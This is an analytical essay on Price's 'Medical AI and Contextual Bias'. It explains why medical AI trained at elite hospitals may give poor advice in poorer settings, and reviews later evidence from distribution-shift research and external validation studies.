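# "Medical AI and Contextual Bias" by W. Nicholson Price II (2019)

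## The article's claim, and why medical AI is trained at leading hospitals

In *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (2019), published in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, W. Nicholson Price II argues that AI trained at leading hospitals will tend to give worse advice in poorer settings, where it could otherwise do the most good. Price is a law professor at the University of Michigan with a doctorate in biology.

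Price calls the resulting errors contextual bias. They can occur even if the hospital that supplied the records treated everyone superbly and fairly, because other places have different patients and different means of treating them. One of his examples is chemotherapy that is safe only with specialist nurses on hand. The more familiar worry about AI and bias concerns flawed data. For example, a program that learns from arrest records can pick up racial patterns in whom the police arrest.

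Price was making a prediction. He wrote that the conditions for these problems existed by 2019, but he could not yet "point to instances where such problems have happened", and he acknowledged that careful developers and regulators might prevent them without new policy. AI that recommends treatments for individual patients, which is very important to his argument, was still largely in development. He gave the warning early because he thought pervasive bias would be "easier to avoid than to fix".

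### Copying a specialist

A developer trains a medical algorithm on records of past patients, each paired with the answer the algorithm should learn to give, such as a diagnosis or later outcome. The algorithm starts with poor guesses and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until its guesses come close to the recorded answers. The developer then tests it on new patients. The resulting rules are often too complex for anyone to understand, which is why Price uses the term "black-box medicine." The algorithm also cannot account for circumstances missing from its records.

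Price is interested in AI's promise to let ordinary providers give care at the level of excellent specialists, which he calls democratizing expertise. As he puts it, "an algorithm is easier to copy than an oncologist", though the receiving clinic still needs computers and properly formatted data. In *Four Roles for Artificial Intelligence in the Medical System* (2018), a short earlier piece, he had stressed that the aim was to help non-specialists and that AI was unlikely to replace many physicians soon. The need is greatest where physicians are scarce. Liberia had 298 doctors for 4.5 million people in 2016, six of them ophthalmologists, and in rural India one doctor can be responsible for 30,000 residents. Price sees a trade-off between ease and benefit. Moving an AI system from a top cancer center to a slightly less well-funded hospital is fairly easy but changes little, while moving it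 to a clinic without specialists is much harder but could transform care.

IDx-DR is Price's clearest example of the promise of medical AI. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, and diabetic patients should see an ophthalmologist every year so that treatment can start early, but many cannot. With IDx-DR, someone with minimal training photographs the retina using a largely automated camera. One algorithm then checks the picture's quality and another decides whether the patient has more than mild disease, as Price explains in a companion article, *Artificial Intelligence in the Medical System* (2019). Patients who do should seek further care, and the others should come back in a year. The developer trained the system on images that expert ophthalmologists had labeled. For the clinical trials, it sought out operators who had never learned to use a retinal camera.

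IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. As IBM described it, the software used machine learning to identify the type of cancer from a patient's records, and its recommendations followed what oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer center, would prefer for a similar patient. IBM licensed the product to hundreds of hospitals worldwide.

Price warns that Watson is a problematic example because IBM's account seemed to differ from actual practice and details were scarce. In 2018, the health news site STAT reported that the system learned from invented patient records that doctors wrote to resemble typical cases. Price analyzes the product as IBM described it, reasoning that IBM at least aspired to that description. If STAT was right, Watson is weak evidence of what happens when a program learns from a hospital's real records, but it is still a good example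 of a company selling one elite hospital's judgment to everyone else.

### Five pressures toward the same hospitals

Price calls academic medical centers and other well-funded hospitals with expert staff and good data systems "High-Resource Hospitals." They deliver a small part of all care; academic medical centers make up 6% of US hospitals by one count he cites and 2 to 2.5% by another. Medical AI developers still choose to work with them. IBM worked with Sloan Kettering, and the maker of IDx-DR worked with the University of Iowa and the University of Arizona. Price gives five reasons for this choice and treats the first as the most important.

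One reason medical AI is trained at leading hospitals is that they have the data. In 2008, only about 10% of US hospitals had electronic health records, and according to Price, those were High-Resource Hospitals. Developers who wanted to follow patients over many years therefore had few sources of data. By 2017, essentially every US hospital and about 90% of office practices had electronic records. Price acknowledges that this part of the problem shrinks with time. A hospital that adopted electronic records in 2015 now has more than a decade of them.

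Besides having records, someone has to ensure that staff enter the right data in the right format, and then build a database and check it for errors. Privacy law adds work. Price reads the federal privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) as barring providers from using identifiable records for research without authorization. The provider must either ask each patient, which is laborious and can skew the sample, or remove identifying details, which makes it hard to link data from different places. Informed consent rules and ethics board reviews add more work. A large academic hospital can do all this far more easily than a solo rural practice. *Obermeyer Written Testimony* (2025), addressed to Congress, makes a similar complaint. In it, the Berkeley health researcher Ziad Obermeyer called US health records "dramatically under-used because of red tape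 and frictions in access".

The second reason is reputation. Developers can more easily sell hospitals an algorithm that learned from famous doctors, and IBM advertised Watson's "expert training" at Sloan Kettering. Price's evidence for this reason was the view of a lawyer for a major developer. He knew of no empirical study of how providers decide to adopt such products.

The third pressure is review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates much medical AI as a medical device. When Price interviewed a senior FDA official in 2018, the agency had no explicit standard for the source or quality of training data. He argues only that a cautious company removes one possible objection by using the best data it can get. In a footnote, he concedes that the incentive could instead favor places where existing care is poor, since a product may show a larger benefit there.

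The type of FDA review also affects who can sue. For premarket approval, the stricter route, a company must show that its device is safe and effective. For 510(k) clearance, it need only show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Federal law bars states from adding their own safety requirements to federal requirements for a device, and a successful state lawsuit over negligent design counts as adding one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval imposes federal requirements on the particular device and so blocks most of these suits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed suits over a cleared device because clearance is a finding of equivalence, not safety. Even after approval, a patient can still sue a company for breaking the FDA's own requirements.

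Price reasons that if elite data make approval easier to get, they also indirectly protect the developer from lawsuits. Hardly any AI developers have this protection, though, because very few AI products go through premarket approval. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that of the 691 AI devices the FDA had authorized by 2023, 668 went through clearance and three through premarket approval. The other 20 went through De Novo review, a route for new kinds of device that pose low or moderate risk. The total had more than doubled to 1,430 by the end of 2025, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that most of the devices authorized in 2025 took pathways that do not require new clinical trials. Price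 describes IDx-DR as approved, but the FDA announcement he cites uses the vaguer word "permits".

Tort liability, the risk of having to pay for injuries, also encourages developers to train at leading hospitals. A developer can more easily show due care if its program learned from excellent doctors, and if every developer trains at leading hospitals, a court could come to see training elsewhere as careless. Price doubts that liability is a main incentive, because an injured patient would have to prove that an opaque recommendation caused the harm, and courts have been reluctant to find liability for software.

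Fifth, insurers may treat the fame of a product's training hospital as a sign of quality when they decide whether to pay for it. The administrators of Medicare, the country's largest payer, once suggested tying payment to the type of FDA review by paying less for certain genetic cancer tests that the agency had only cleared, but they left this out of the final policy.

Price documents the cost and scarcity of data, but his evidence for the other four pressures is plausible reasoning and a few interviews. One industry insider told him that available data was a "need to have" and easier FDA review a "nice to have".

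### Where the training patients come from

Price's main evidence of concentration is MIMIC, a free database of de-identified intensive care records. Over 500 medical AI studies had used it by 2019, and all its patients came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard-affiliated hospital in Boston. Roger Mark of MIT, a founder of the platform that hosts MIMIC, told STAT that it was "the only one in town, pretty much". The researchers who used it were mostly writing papers, so they did not need FDA clearance, payment from insurers or protection from lawsuits. They still relied on data from a single hospital, which suggests that scarce data can produce this concentration with little influence from the law.

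Researchers have kept using MIMIC. *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research* (Kallout, Lamer and colleagues, 2025) found 1,307 clinical studies based on open intensive-care databases up to August 2022, and 905 of them used one version of MIMIC, MIMIC-III. Fewer than half of the 1,307 were prediction studies, so the count covers more than AI research. Vivek Natarajan, a health-technology researcher at Google DeepMind, told Merchant in *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard* that MIMIC and its host platform are "still the standard right now".

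In *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) discuss their study, published in the Journal of the American Medical Association, of 74 papers from 2015 to 2019 that used US patients to train deep-learning algorithms for diagnostic tasks. They could identify the home state of at least one group of patients in 56 of the papers. California appeared in 22, Massachusetts in 15, New York in 14 and Pennsylvania in five, while 34 states did not appear at all. According to Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020), 71% of the studies with a known location used patients from at least one of the top three states, and about 60% used patients only from those states.

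This fits Price's account, but a state is a rough stand-in for a hospital's resources, since California has struggling rural clinics as well as Stanford. The researchers also did not check whether results were worse for patients in the missing states.

More recent counts are by country. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025), a review of 390 clinical models, attributes about 32% to China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, 22% to the European Union and 18% to the United States. Health Imaging's *Lack of diverse datasets in AI research puts patients at risk* describes an earlier and much larger sample, in which the United States supplied 40.8% of datasets and China 13.7%. The samples differ, and a model's country need not be its patients' country, so these figures don't establish a shift away from American hospitals. More than half of the 1,307 studies that Kallout and colleagues reviewed had a corresponding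 author in China, but most of those must have used patients from Boston, because nearly all the studies relied on MIMIC, whose patients were treated there.

Poor and rural places are still nearly absent from research on medical AI. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of AI already approved or in clinical use. About 95% of the patient groups came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries, and none came from a low-income country. Within China and the United States, most came from affluent areas. Researchers evaluated the tools on these patients, so the figures are only indirect evidence about training. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (2025) found only 26 studies since 2010 on AI or the data systems behind it in the rural United States, and half of them reported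 a lack of data and analytic resources as a limitation.

Outsiders can seldom find out where the training data for products on the market came from. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found study locations for only 18.4% of devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) found that the FDA's adverse-event reports contain no information on where training data came from or whom they represent.

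*Position* (2026), which surveys medical AI models since 2023, reports that developers now train mostly on text such as publications and clinical guidelines, though many also use patient notes and images. A model trained this way does not reflect one hospital's patients in the way Price described, but it may well reflect the assumptions of the people who wrote the guidelines. Stanford Medicine (2026), by contrast, describes models trained on tens of millions of health records. Testing has changed more slowly. In early 2025, Stanford HAI's *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025) reported that only 5% of studies evaluating language models in health care used health records, and that most published results relied on MIMIC or private data.

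### Why removing one cause may change nothing

Price calls the reliance on High-Resource Hospitals "over-determined" in some cases, meaning that it has several causes and any one of them might be enough. A reform aimed at only one cause could therefore leave that reliance in place. If the government paid for excellent data systems in every community hospital, a company could train on records from all over the country, but it might still pick Sloan Kettering because the name helps sell the product and looks safer to regulators and courts. If instead the FDA made it easier to rely on data from ordinary hospitals, developers would still have very little such data to use.

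How far this is true depends on how strong the weaker pressures are, which Price does not measure. In intensive-care research, a free database called eICU pools patients from many US hospitals, yet it appears in only 196 of the studies that Kallout and colleagues counted. Habit and eICU's later release probably explain much of that gap, and neither is on Price's list. Still, the gap suggests that making broader data available is not enough to get developers to stop relying on a leading hospital.

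Price makes two exceptions. The first is for data so standardized that their origin hardly matters, such as data from eye examinations, where the field has agreed on reference images and diagnoses. IDx-DR, his best example of democratized expertise, is therefore among the products to which his argument applies least.

The other exception is data from abroad. The US government required hospitals to adopt electronic records but left the choice of system to the market, so records from different hospitals are hard to combine. Price writes that in China and some other countries, the central government mandates particular systems, which makes data collection more widespread and uniform. An algorithm trained on foreign data may therefore depend less on elite hospitals. Google worked with a chain of Indian eye hospitals on its retinal software, which falls under both exceptions. However, Price adds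 in a footnote that the software had already run into difficulties in field clinics.

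## How advice learned at one hospital becomes wrong at another

Price contrasts contextual bias with bias that is already in the data. One of his examples of the latter is a 2019 study in *Science*, in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm for predicting patients' health risks. The algorithm actually predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on comparable white patients, the algorithm underrated Black patients' risks.

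The cost algorithm's error would occur even at the hospital that supplied the records, whereas contextual bias appears only when an algorithm is used at another hospital. The cost algorithm's developer could have fixed the error by predicting illness instead of spending, perhaps from the same records, but fixing contextual bias requires information that the original hospital may not have. One product can have both faults because, as Price notes, care at leading hospitals may itself be biased.

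Price also sets aside technical faults, such as incompatible record systems. For example, an algorithm from Washington state for finding lung cancer patients who might respond to certain drugs did poorly in Kentucky, partly because the records there used different language. He is more interested in errors that would remain after engineers fixed such problems. He traces these errors to differences in patients and resources, and also raises a separate concern about cost.

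### Different patients

In Price's two main examples of patient differences, researchers drew a conclusion from one population that misled doctors about another. Neither example involves AI, but he argues that an algorithm could easily learn the same kind of mistake.

One example is genetic testing for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart wall and can kill young athletes who had no symptoms. Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, searched genetic data from about 6,500 Americans for mutations thought to cause the disease. Five were far too common to be major causes of a disease that affects one person in 500. Depending on the mutation, 2.9% to 27.1% of Black Americans carried it, compared with 0.02% to 2.9% of white Americans.

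The studies that first linked these mutations to disease had compared patients with small groups of other people, 85 in one study and 100 in another. None had explicitly included people of African ancestry. If a harmless mutation is common only among Black people, it can look like a cause of disease when a Black patient has it and nobody in a mostly white comparison group does. Manrai and colleagues calculated that a comparison group of 200 people, 10% of them Black, would have had a 50% chance of showing that one of the mutations was harmless.

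Price writes that "many black patients" were told they were at risk. The study documents seven patients with false results at one Boston laboratory between 2005 and 2007. Five were of African ancestry, and the ancestry of the other two was not recorded. All seven already had a diagnosis or signs of the disease, so much of the danger was to their relatives, who could face prolonged screening if they shared the harmless mutation or wrongly conclude they were safe if they lacked it.

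His other example is clopidogrel, sold as Plavix to prevent heart attacks and strokes. The liver has to convert it into its active form, mainly with the enzyme CYP2C19. By Price's figures, a gene variant that weakens the drug appears in 10–20% of people of European descent, 23–45% of people of East Asian descent and 40–77% of Pacific Islanders. A UK guideline, *CYP2C19 genotype testing for clopidogrel*, reports a similar pattern for one common variant, with frequencies of about 15% in European populations and 60% in native Oceanians. But 95% of the participants in the early trials were of European descent, which made the drug seem more broadly effective than it is.

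Hawaii, which has many residents of Asian and Pacific Islander descent, sued the makers for failing to disclose this. In 2024, a court ordered them to pay $916 million (McAvoy, *Hawaii court orders Bristol Myers Squibb and Sanofi to pay the state*, 2024). The state then settled its claims against one of them, Bristol-Myers Squibb (Hawaii Attorney General, *Settlement Agreement & Release*, 2025).

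For AI, it matters whether leading hospitals have different patients from other hospitals. Price cites a study of New York City in 2009. After accounting for insurance, age and gender, it found that the city's academic medical centers admitted white patients at three times the rate of Black patients. The study found no such underrepresentation in Boston, where the patients in the MIMIC database were treated. How much such differences matter also depends on the task. Price suggests that retinas may look much the same in any population but that skin varies, and collections of skin images for training AI contained few pictures of darker skin.

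Patients at different hospitals can also differ in how likely they are to be ill. The sickest may seek out famous hospitals, and other doctors have often examined and referred them first. This difference alone can make a positive result less reliable elsewhere. A hypothetical test detects 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). At a specialist hospital, 300 of every 1,000 patients tested have the disease. The test flags 270 of them, along with 70 of the 700 healthy patients, so 79% of its positive results are right. At a community clinic, only 50 of every 1,000 have the disease. The test flags 45 of them and 95 healthy patients, so just 32% of its positive results are right. A clinician there who has read that the test is 90% accurate may not expect about two-thirds of its positive results to be wrong.

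Disease rates can differ even more between research datasets. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 from iCAD. The iCAD rate presumably reflects how the cases were selected, since no ordinary clinic has a rate that high.

### Different resources

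The second source of error is that hospitals differ in what they can safely do, even for identical patients. In the simplest case, an algorithm recommends a machine or drug that the clinic lacks. Price considers this fairly harmless because staff can see the problem and ignore the advice. He worries more about algorithms recommending treatments that a clinic can provide, but not well.

Price's main example, which comes from a general surgeon, is gallbladder removal. Inflamed gallbladders are common, and surgeons remove them in a low-risk keyhole operation. Occasionally, partway through the operation, the surgeon finds signs of gallbladder cancer, which is rare and very aggressive. The surgeon can try to remove the cancer and some surrounding tissue immediately, which gives the patient the best chance of long-term survival if it goes well. But this takes more skill and special instruments,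 and a mistake can injure the liver or spread cancer through the abdomen. The alternative is to stop and send the patient to a better-equipped hospital, which delays treatment but adds almost no other risk. An algorithm that had learned only from highly skilled surgeons could recommend going ahead in a hospital where stopping is wiser. Price adds that some surgeons in community hospitals already make this mistake without AI.

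The same reasoning applies to his chemotherapy example, in which the specialist nurses make the difference. In general, the best treatment for patient x at a hospital with resources r is the action a that maximizes

E[outcome | patient x, action a, resources r],

where E means the average outcome to expect. Records from one hospital contain many patients and several treatments, but roughly one level of r. They can show which treatment works best at that level, provided that the developer accounts for why doctors chose each treatment. They contain no information about how the ranking changes when r falls. An algorithm that simply copies specialists' choices, as IBM said Watson for Oncology did, has the same problem, because the specialists chose with their own hospital in mind.

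Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong drug causes a dangerous complication in 20% of patients and cures 60% of those who survive its side effects, while a mild drug is safe and cures 55%. The better choice depends on how often the hospital fails to save patients with the complication.

| Complications that are fatal | Patients killed by the strong drug | Cured by the strong drug | Cured by the mild drug |
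|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 59.4% | 55% |
| about 42% | about 8.3% | 55% | 55% |
| 60% | 12% | 52.8% | 55% |

At a leading hospital where 5% of patients with the complication die, the strong drug is the better choice. At a clinic where 60% die, it cures fewer people than the mild drug and kills 12 in every 100. The mild drug becomes the better choice when the death rate passes about 42%. A million more records from the leading hospital would make the figure of 59.4% more precise but would not show that the advice is wrong for the clinic. The clinic's own death rate from the complication would be enough to correct the advice if the algorithm had some way to use it. Clinicians can describe local conditions to a language model, but the systems Price had in mind had no such input unless the developer built one.

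### Is diagnosis exempt?

Price thinks that differences in resources affect which treatment an algorithm should recommend, but not which diagnosis is correct. If a patient has bleeding around the brain, the correct diagnosis is the same at Massachusetts General Hospital and at a rural clinic in Nigeria, though an algorithm may make more mistakes in one place than the other.

This is true of the disease, but many diagnostic products also recommend what to do next, as IDx-DR does when it advises seeking further care or waiting a year. The developer must decide how likely disease must be before the product recommends a referral. If B is the benefit of referring a sick patient and C is the harm of referring a healthy one, referral is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above C/(B + C).

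If B is nine times C in a city, the threshold there is 10%. If an unnecessary referral from a village does three times as much harm, because it means a long journey and uses up a scarce appointment, the village's threshold is 25%. Scarcity can also lower the threshold, because a patient who is unlikely to come back next year loses more from a missed diagnosis today. If no one can treat the disease, a referral has little point. So two clinics could agree on every patient's probability of disease and still be right to refer different patients.

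The diagnosis in the training records can also depend on equipment. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes how doctors assign some cancer patients to different stages when a hospital gets more sensitive diagnostic tools, although the patients' health has not changed. An algorithm trained on those labels may not suit a clinic that stages its patients with older equipment. Price's distinction therefore holds for what is wrong with the patient, but less well for what doctors record and what they should do for the patient.

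### Cost

Academic medical centers tend to treat patients more intensively than other hospitals. Price expects algorithms to learn this pattern and recommend the same intensive care in places that can less easily afford it. He imagines an algorithm that keeps recommending PET scans, an expensive kind of imaging, at a community hospital without a scanner. At first staff can only ignore the advice, but after seeing it many times, they may press the hospital to buy a scanner.

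Price acknowledges that the purchase might be justified, and software may save money in other ways, for instance by doing the work of an extra diagnostician. Some studies have found that teaching hospitals have lower death rates, so part of their extra spending may be worthwhile. Price also cites a 2019 study suggesting that these hospitals may not be as expensive as researchers had thought. Cost is therefore the most speculative of the three channels, since it requires leading hospitals to overspend by the receiving hospital's standards, the algorithm to learn that pattern of care, and someone to pay for the result. More intensive care could also burden poor patients in particular, because they find it harder to return for frequent follow-up visits.

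### Why reweighting patients fixes only some of this

Computer scientists study much of this problem under the name "distribution shift", which means that the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Price cites one of their papers, Subbaswamy and Saria's *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018), but thought legal scholars had neglected the subject.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, distinguishes three kinds of shift. Here, X is the patient data the algorithm uses, and Y is the outcome it predicts.

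- In covariate shift, the mix of patients, P(X), changes, but patients with the same X still have the same chance of each outcome.
- In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but it looks the same in the people who have it.
- In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so patients who look identical to the algorithm now have different chances of the outcome.

Concept shift can also happen within a single hospital. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan's hospital turned off a sepsis alarm in April 2020. Covid-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the alarm was going off without good reason.

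Many of the patient differences Price describes are covariate or label shifts. The standard correction is importance weighting, in which developers count each training record more or less heavily so that the training patients resemble those at the new site. If a quarter of the training patients are over 70 but half of the new site's patients are, each older patient's record counts double and each younger patient's counts as two-thirds of a record.

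A similar correction works for the invented diagnostic test. The disease is one-sixth as common at the clinic, so the 270 correct alarms count as 45. Healthy patients are more common there, so the 70 false alarms count as 95. After the correction, 45 of 140 alarms are correct, which matches the clinic's true figure of 32%. The developer needs to know how common the disease is at the clinic, but doesn't need any test results from there. The correction doesn't improve the test, but it lets the clinician know how far to trust it.

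Reweighting does not correct the algorithm's choice between the two drugs, because the leading hospital and the clinic differ in what happens to a patient after treatment, which is a concept shift. If both had the same mix of patients, every record would keep its original weight and the algorithm would still recommend the strong drug. Adding the hospital's resources to X does not help if all the records come from one hospital, because there are no records from poorly equipped hospitals to weight more heavily.

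Reweighting cannot always correct for patient differences either. If a study includes no Black participants, it has none to give more weight to. With clopidogrel, a developer can give more weight to the few trial participants who had the gene variant, but only if the record includes the gene. Otherwise, two patients with identical records may respond differently to the drug, and the problem becomes a concept shift. So Price's two channels do not neatly separate the errors that reweighting can fix from those it cannot.

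Butler and colleagues write that different kinds of shift occur together more often than not in health care. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a study in which several leading corrections for shift failed to improve predictions of death across hospitals in the eICU database.

Subbaswamy and Saria propose leaving out information whose link to the outcome is likely to change, before the model is moved. A case in Butler and colleagues shows why this can help. Suppose a clinic prescribes the dementia drug donepezil only to patients with advanced symptoms. A model trained there will treat a prescription as a sign that severe dementia is near. At a clinic that prescribes the drug early, the model will raise false alarms, so it may do better without the prescription data. But an algorithm that recommends treatments cannot leave out the treatment's effect,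 because it has to predict that effect.

Much like Price, Finlayson and colleagues warn that models from academic settings may not work in community use. Their checklist includes changes in equipment, patients, diseases and habits of practice. It doesn't include whether a clinic can safely carry out what the algorithm recommends, though they do not claim the list is complete. Price adds this question to the technical work on dataset shift.

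### "Isn't all medicine contextual?"

Price raises the obvious objection that AI poses no special problem here. Researchers test most treatments in one set of places, and doctors use them in many others. Doctors in poor areas typically trained at academic medical centers too, and they adapt to local conditions.

One of Price's three replies is that the problem is worth knowing about even if AI is no worse than the rest of medicine, because people expect AI to spread expertise and tailor care to each patient. This reply concedes much of the objection, but it is enough to justify a warning.

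He also argues that opacity makes the errors harder to notice. A doctor who reads in a reference book that a treatment is usually best but needs extensive support can choose something more practical. If an algorithm recommends the same treatment without giving reasons, the doctor cannot tell whether the recommendation reflects something important about the patient or only suits a hospital with many specialists. This argument is weaker when a system gives its real reasons, and even without them, a doctor who knows the local limits may object to the advice.

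The reply that Price considers most important is that algorithms can learn from use. People expect machine learning, unlike a drug, to improve after it is introduced, so they may assume that an algorithm will adapt to each new clinic. Price calls this safeguard "illusory" in poorer settings. An algorithm needs records of what happened to patients to learn from its mistakes, and the clinics where it is most likely to fail often cannot collect such records or send them to the developer. Someone would have to build a data system there, because using the algorithm does not create one.

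*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events has no way to report a change in the mix of patients, because such a change is not an "adverse event". Butler and colleagues note that even when data are sent back, privacy law and a lack of time or computing power can prevent retraining.

Outcome records may also be insufficient if the clinic always follows the algorithm's advice. In the invented drug example, the developer would see that the strong drug cured 52.8% of patients at the clinic instead of the expected 59.4%, which would be a useful warning. But if no one there had received the mild drug, the records would not show that it could have cured 55%.

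## What tests in other hospitals and in poorer countries have found

External validation tests a model on patients from a place that supplied none of its training data. Most of these tests measure whether the model's diagnoses or predictions stay accurate. Price's warning about treatment is harder to test, because someone also has to judge whether the advice suits the clinic that receives it.

### Pneumonia and sepsis

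A year before Price's article, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues published an influential test, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of providers in Indiana. They used the NIH and Mount Sinai images to train neural networks to detect pneumonia, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

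The tests measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

| Training images | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
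| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did clearly worse at the other's hospital. Their smaller drops in Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

The model trained on both hospitals had learned to use the source of an image as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's, and a network correctly identified which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. When the researchers tested the combined model on one hospital at a time, which made the shortcut useless, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. They also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With a tenfold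 difference between the two hospitals' rates, the model did better on new images from those hospitals and worse on images from Indiana.

The errors came from different disease rates combined with technical clues in the images, not from the hospitals' ability to treat pneumonia. In *Distributed Governance of Medical AI* (2022), Price writes, probably about this study, that a pneumonia tool "flopped" at another hospital. "Flopped" is too strong, because AUC fell by 0.025 to 0.116, and two of the five drops could have been due to chance.

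*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the leading US vendor of electronic health records, had built the model and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Across about 38,000 hospital stays, the study found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model caught 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

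An AUC of 0.63 means that in 63% of pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score. It isn't the share of patients the model classified correctly, as Price implies in a footnote when he describes the model as right "only 63% of the time". That share was about 80%, because few patients had sepsis and the model raised no alarm for most of the others. The share classified correctly is a poor measure of a sepsis alarm, since a model that never raised one would have been right about 93% of the time.

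Wong and colleagues worked at the academic medical center of the University of Michigan, Price's own university. Their result therefore shows that a model can fail to transfer to a leading hospital, but it does not show a gap between rich and poor settings. Price mentions two possible technical causes. Hospitals define and bill for sepsis differently, and the model treated an antibiotic order as a sign of risk, although such an order often means a doctor already suspects infection. Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, its AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

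Epic released a second version in November 2022. It trains on local data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 stays at four major US health systems, but results still varied widely between institutions and most alerts were false. The improvement fits the idea that a model should be trained on data from the place that uses it. However, Epic also changed the type of model, so local training may not explain all of the improvement. Local training also requires good local records, which are often missing in the settings Price worries about.

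Models can also become less fair when they move to a new hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues adjusted chest X-ray models so that their error rates were similar across groups such as Black and white patients. The adjustments worked on new patients from the original hospitals but often failed on patients from elsewhere. Models that had picked up less information about patients' demographics tended to stay fairer. Price separates contextual bias from bias in the original data, but this result suggests that a developer who removes bias at one hospital may see it return at the next. The study tested differences in patients and images, but not in the care hospitals could provide.

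### Eye screening in Thailand

Price had already treated eye images as an exception. In his 2022 essay, he hopes that diabetic eye disease, photographed with a uniform camera, looks the same at an academic center in Boston and a clinic in Alabama. Zech and colleagues cite a large study of retinal AI by Ting and colleagues that gives this some support. Its AUC at outside hospitals ranged from 0.889 to 0.983, though agreement with human experts on individual images varied more, from 65.8% to 91.2%.

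But even an accurate model needs a usable photograph. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using Google's eye-screening AI. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no properly darkened room for taking photographs. Slow internet connections delayed uploads and kept patients waiting.

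When the system could not grade an image, the patient was supposed to see an ophthalmologist. For patients who lived far from one, this could mean a long trip and a day off work, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

The Thai clinics resembled the setting Price had in mind, since they were using AI to make up for a shortage of specialists. But most of their problems came from lighting, internet connections and the organization of referrals. Beede and colleagues did not find that the software misread Thai retinas or recommended treatment that the clinics could not carry out. Price had set technical faults aside because engineers could fix them, but in these clinics, fixing them would have required rooms, equipment and staff time. His exception for eye images therefore holds better for the retina itself than for photographing it.

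### From poorer hospitals to poorer countries

Price wrote mainly about the United States. Daniel Weissglass (2022) applies Price's argument to low- and middle-income countries in *Contextual bias, the democratization of healthcare, and medical artificial intelligence*. He considers wider access to care the greatest moral promise of medical AI. Poor countries have persistent shortages of health workers, so he expects that bringing basic care to patients there will matter far more than improving the best care in rich countries.

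He then argues that this promise is at risk because rich countries develop almost all medical AI. Differences between rich and poor countries are much larger than those between two American hospitals, so he expects an "extraordinary risk" of contextual bias. He objects to "unreflective" use of imported AI and proposes policies to make its use safer rather than to keep it out.

Weissglass gives reasons to expect harm but does not measure it. His premise about where AI comes from also needs updating, since China now supplies a large share of medical models and datasets. The premise still fits the poorest countries, which supplied none of the patient groups in the review by Chen and colleagues. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* extends the concern to regulation. Countries with little regulatory capacity may rely on American or European approval, and so assume that the standards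 behind it suit their own clinics.

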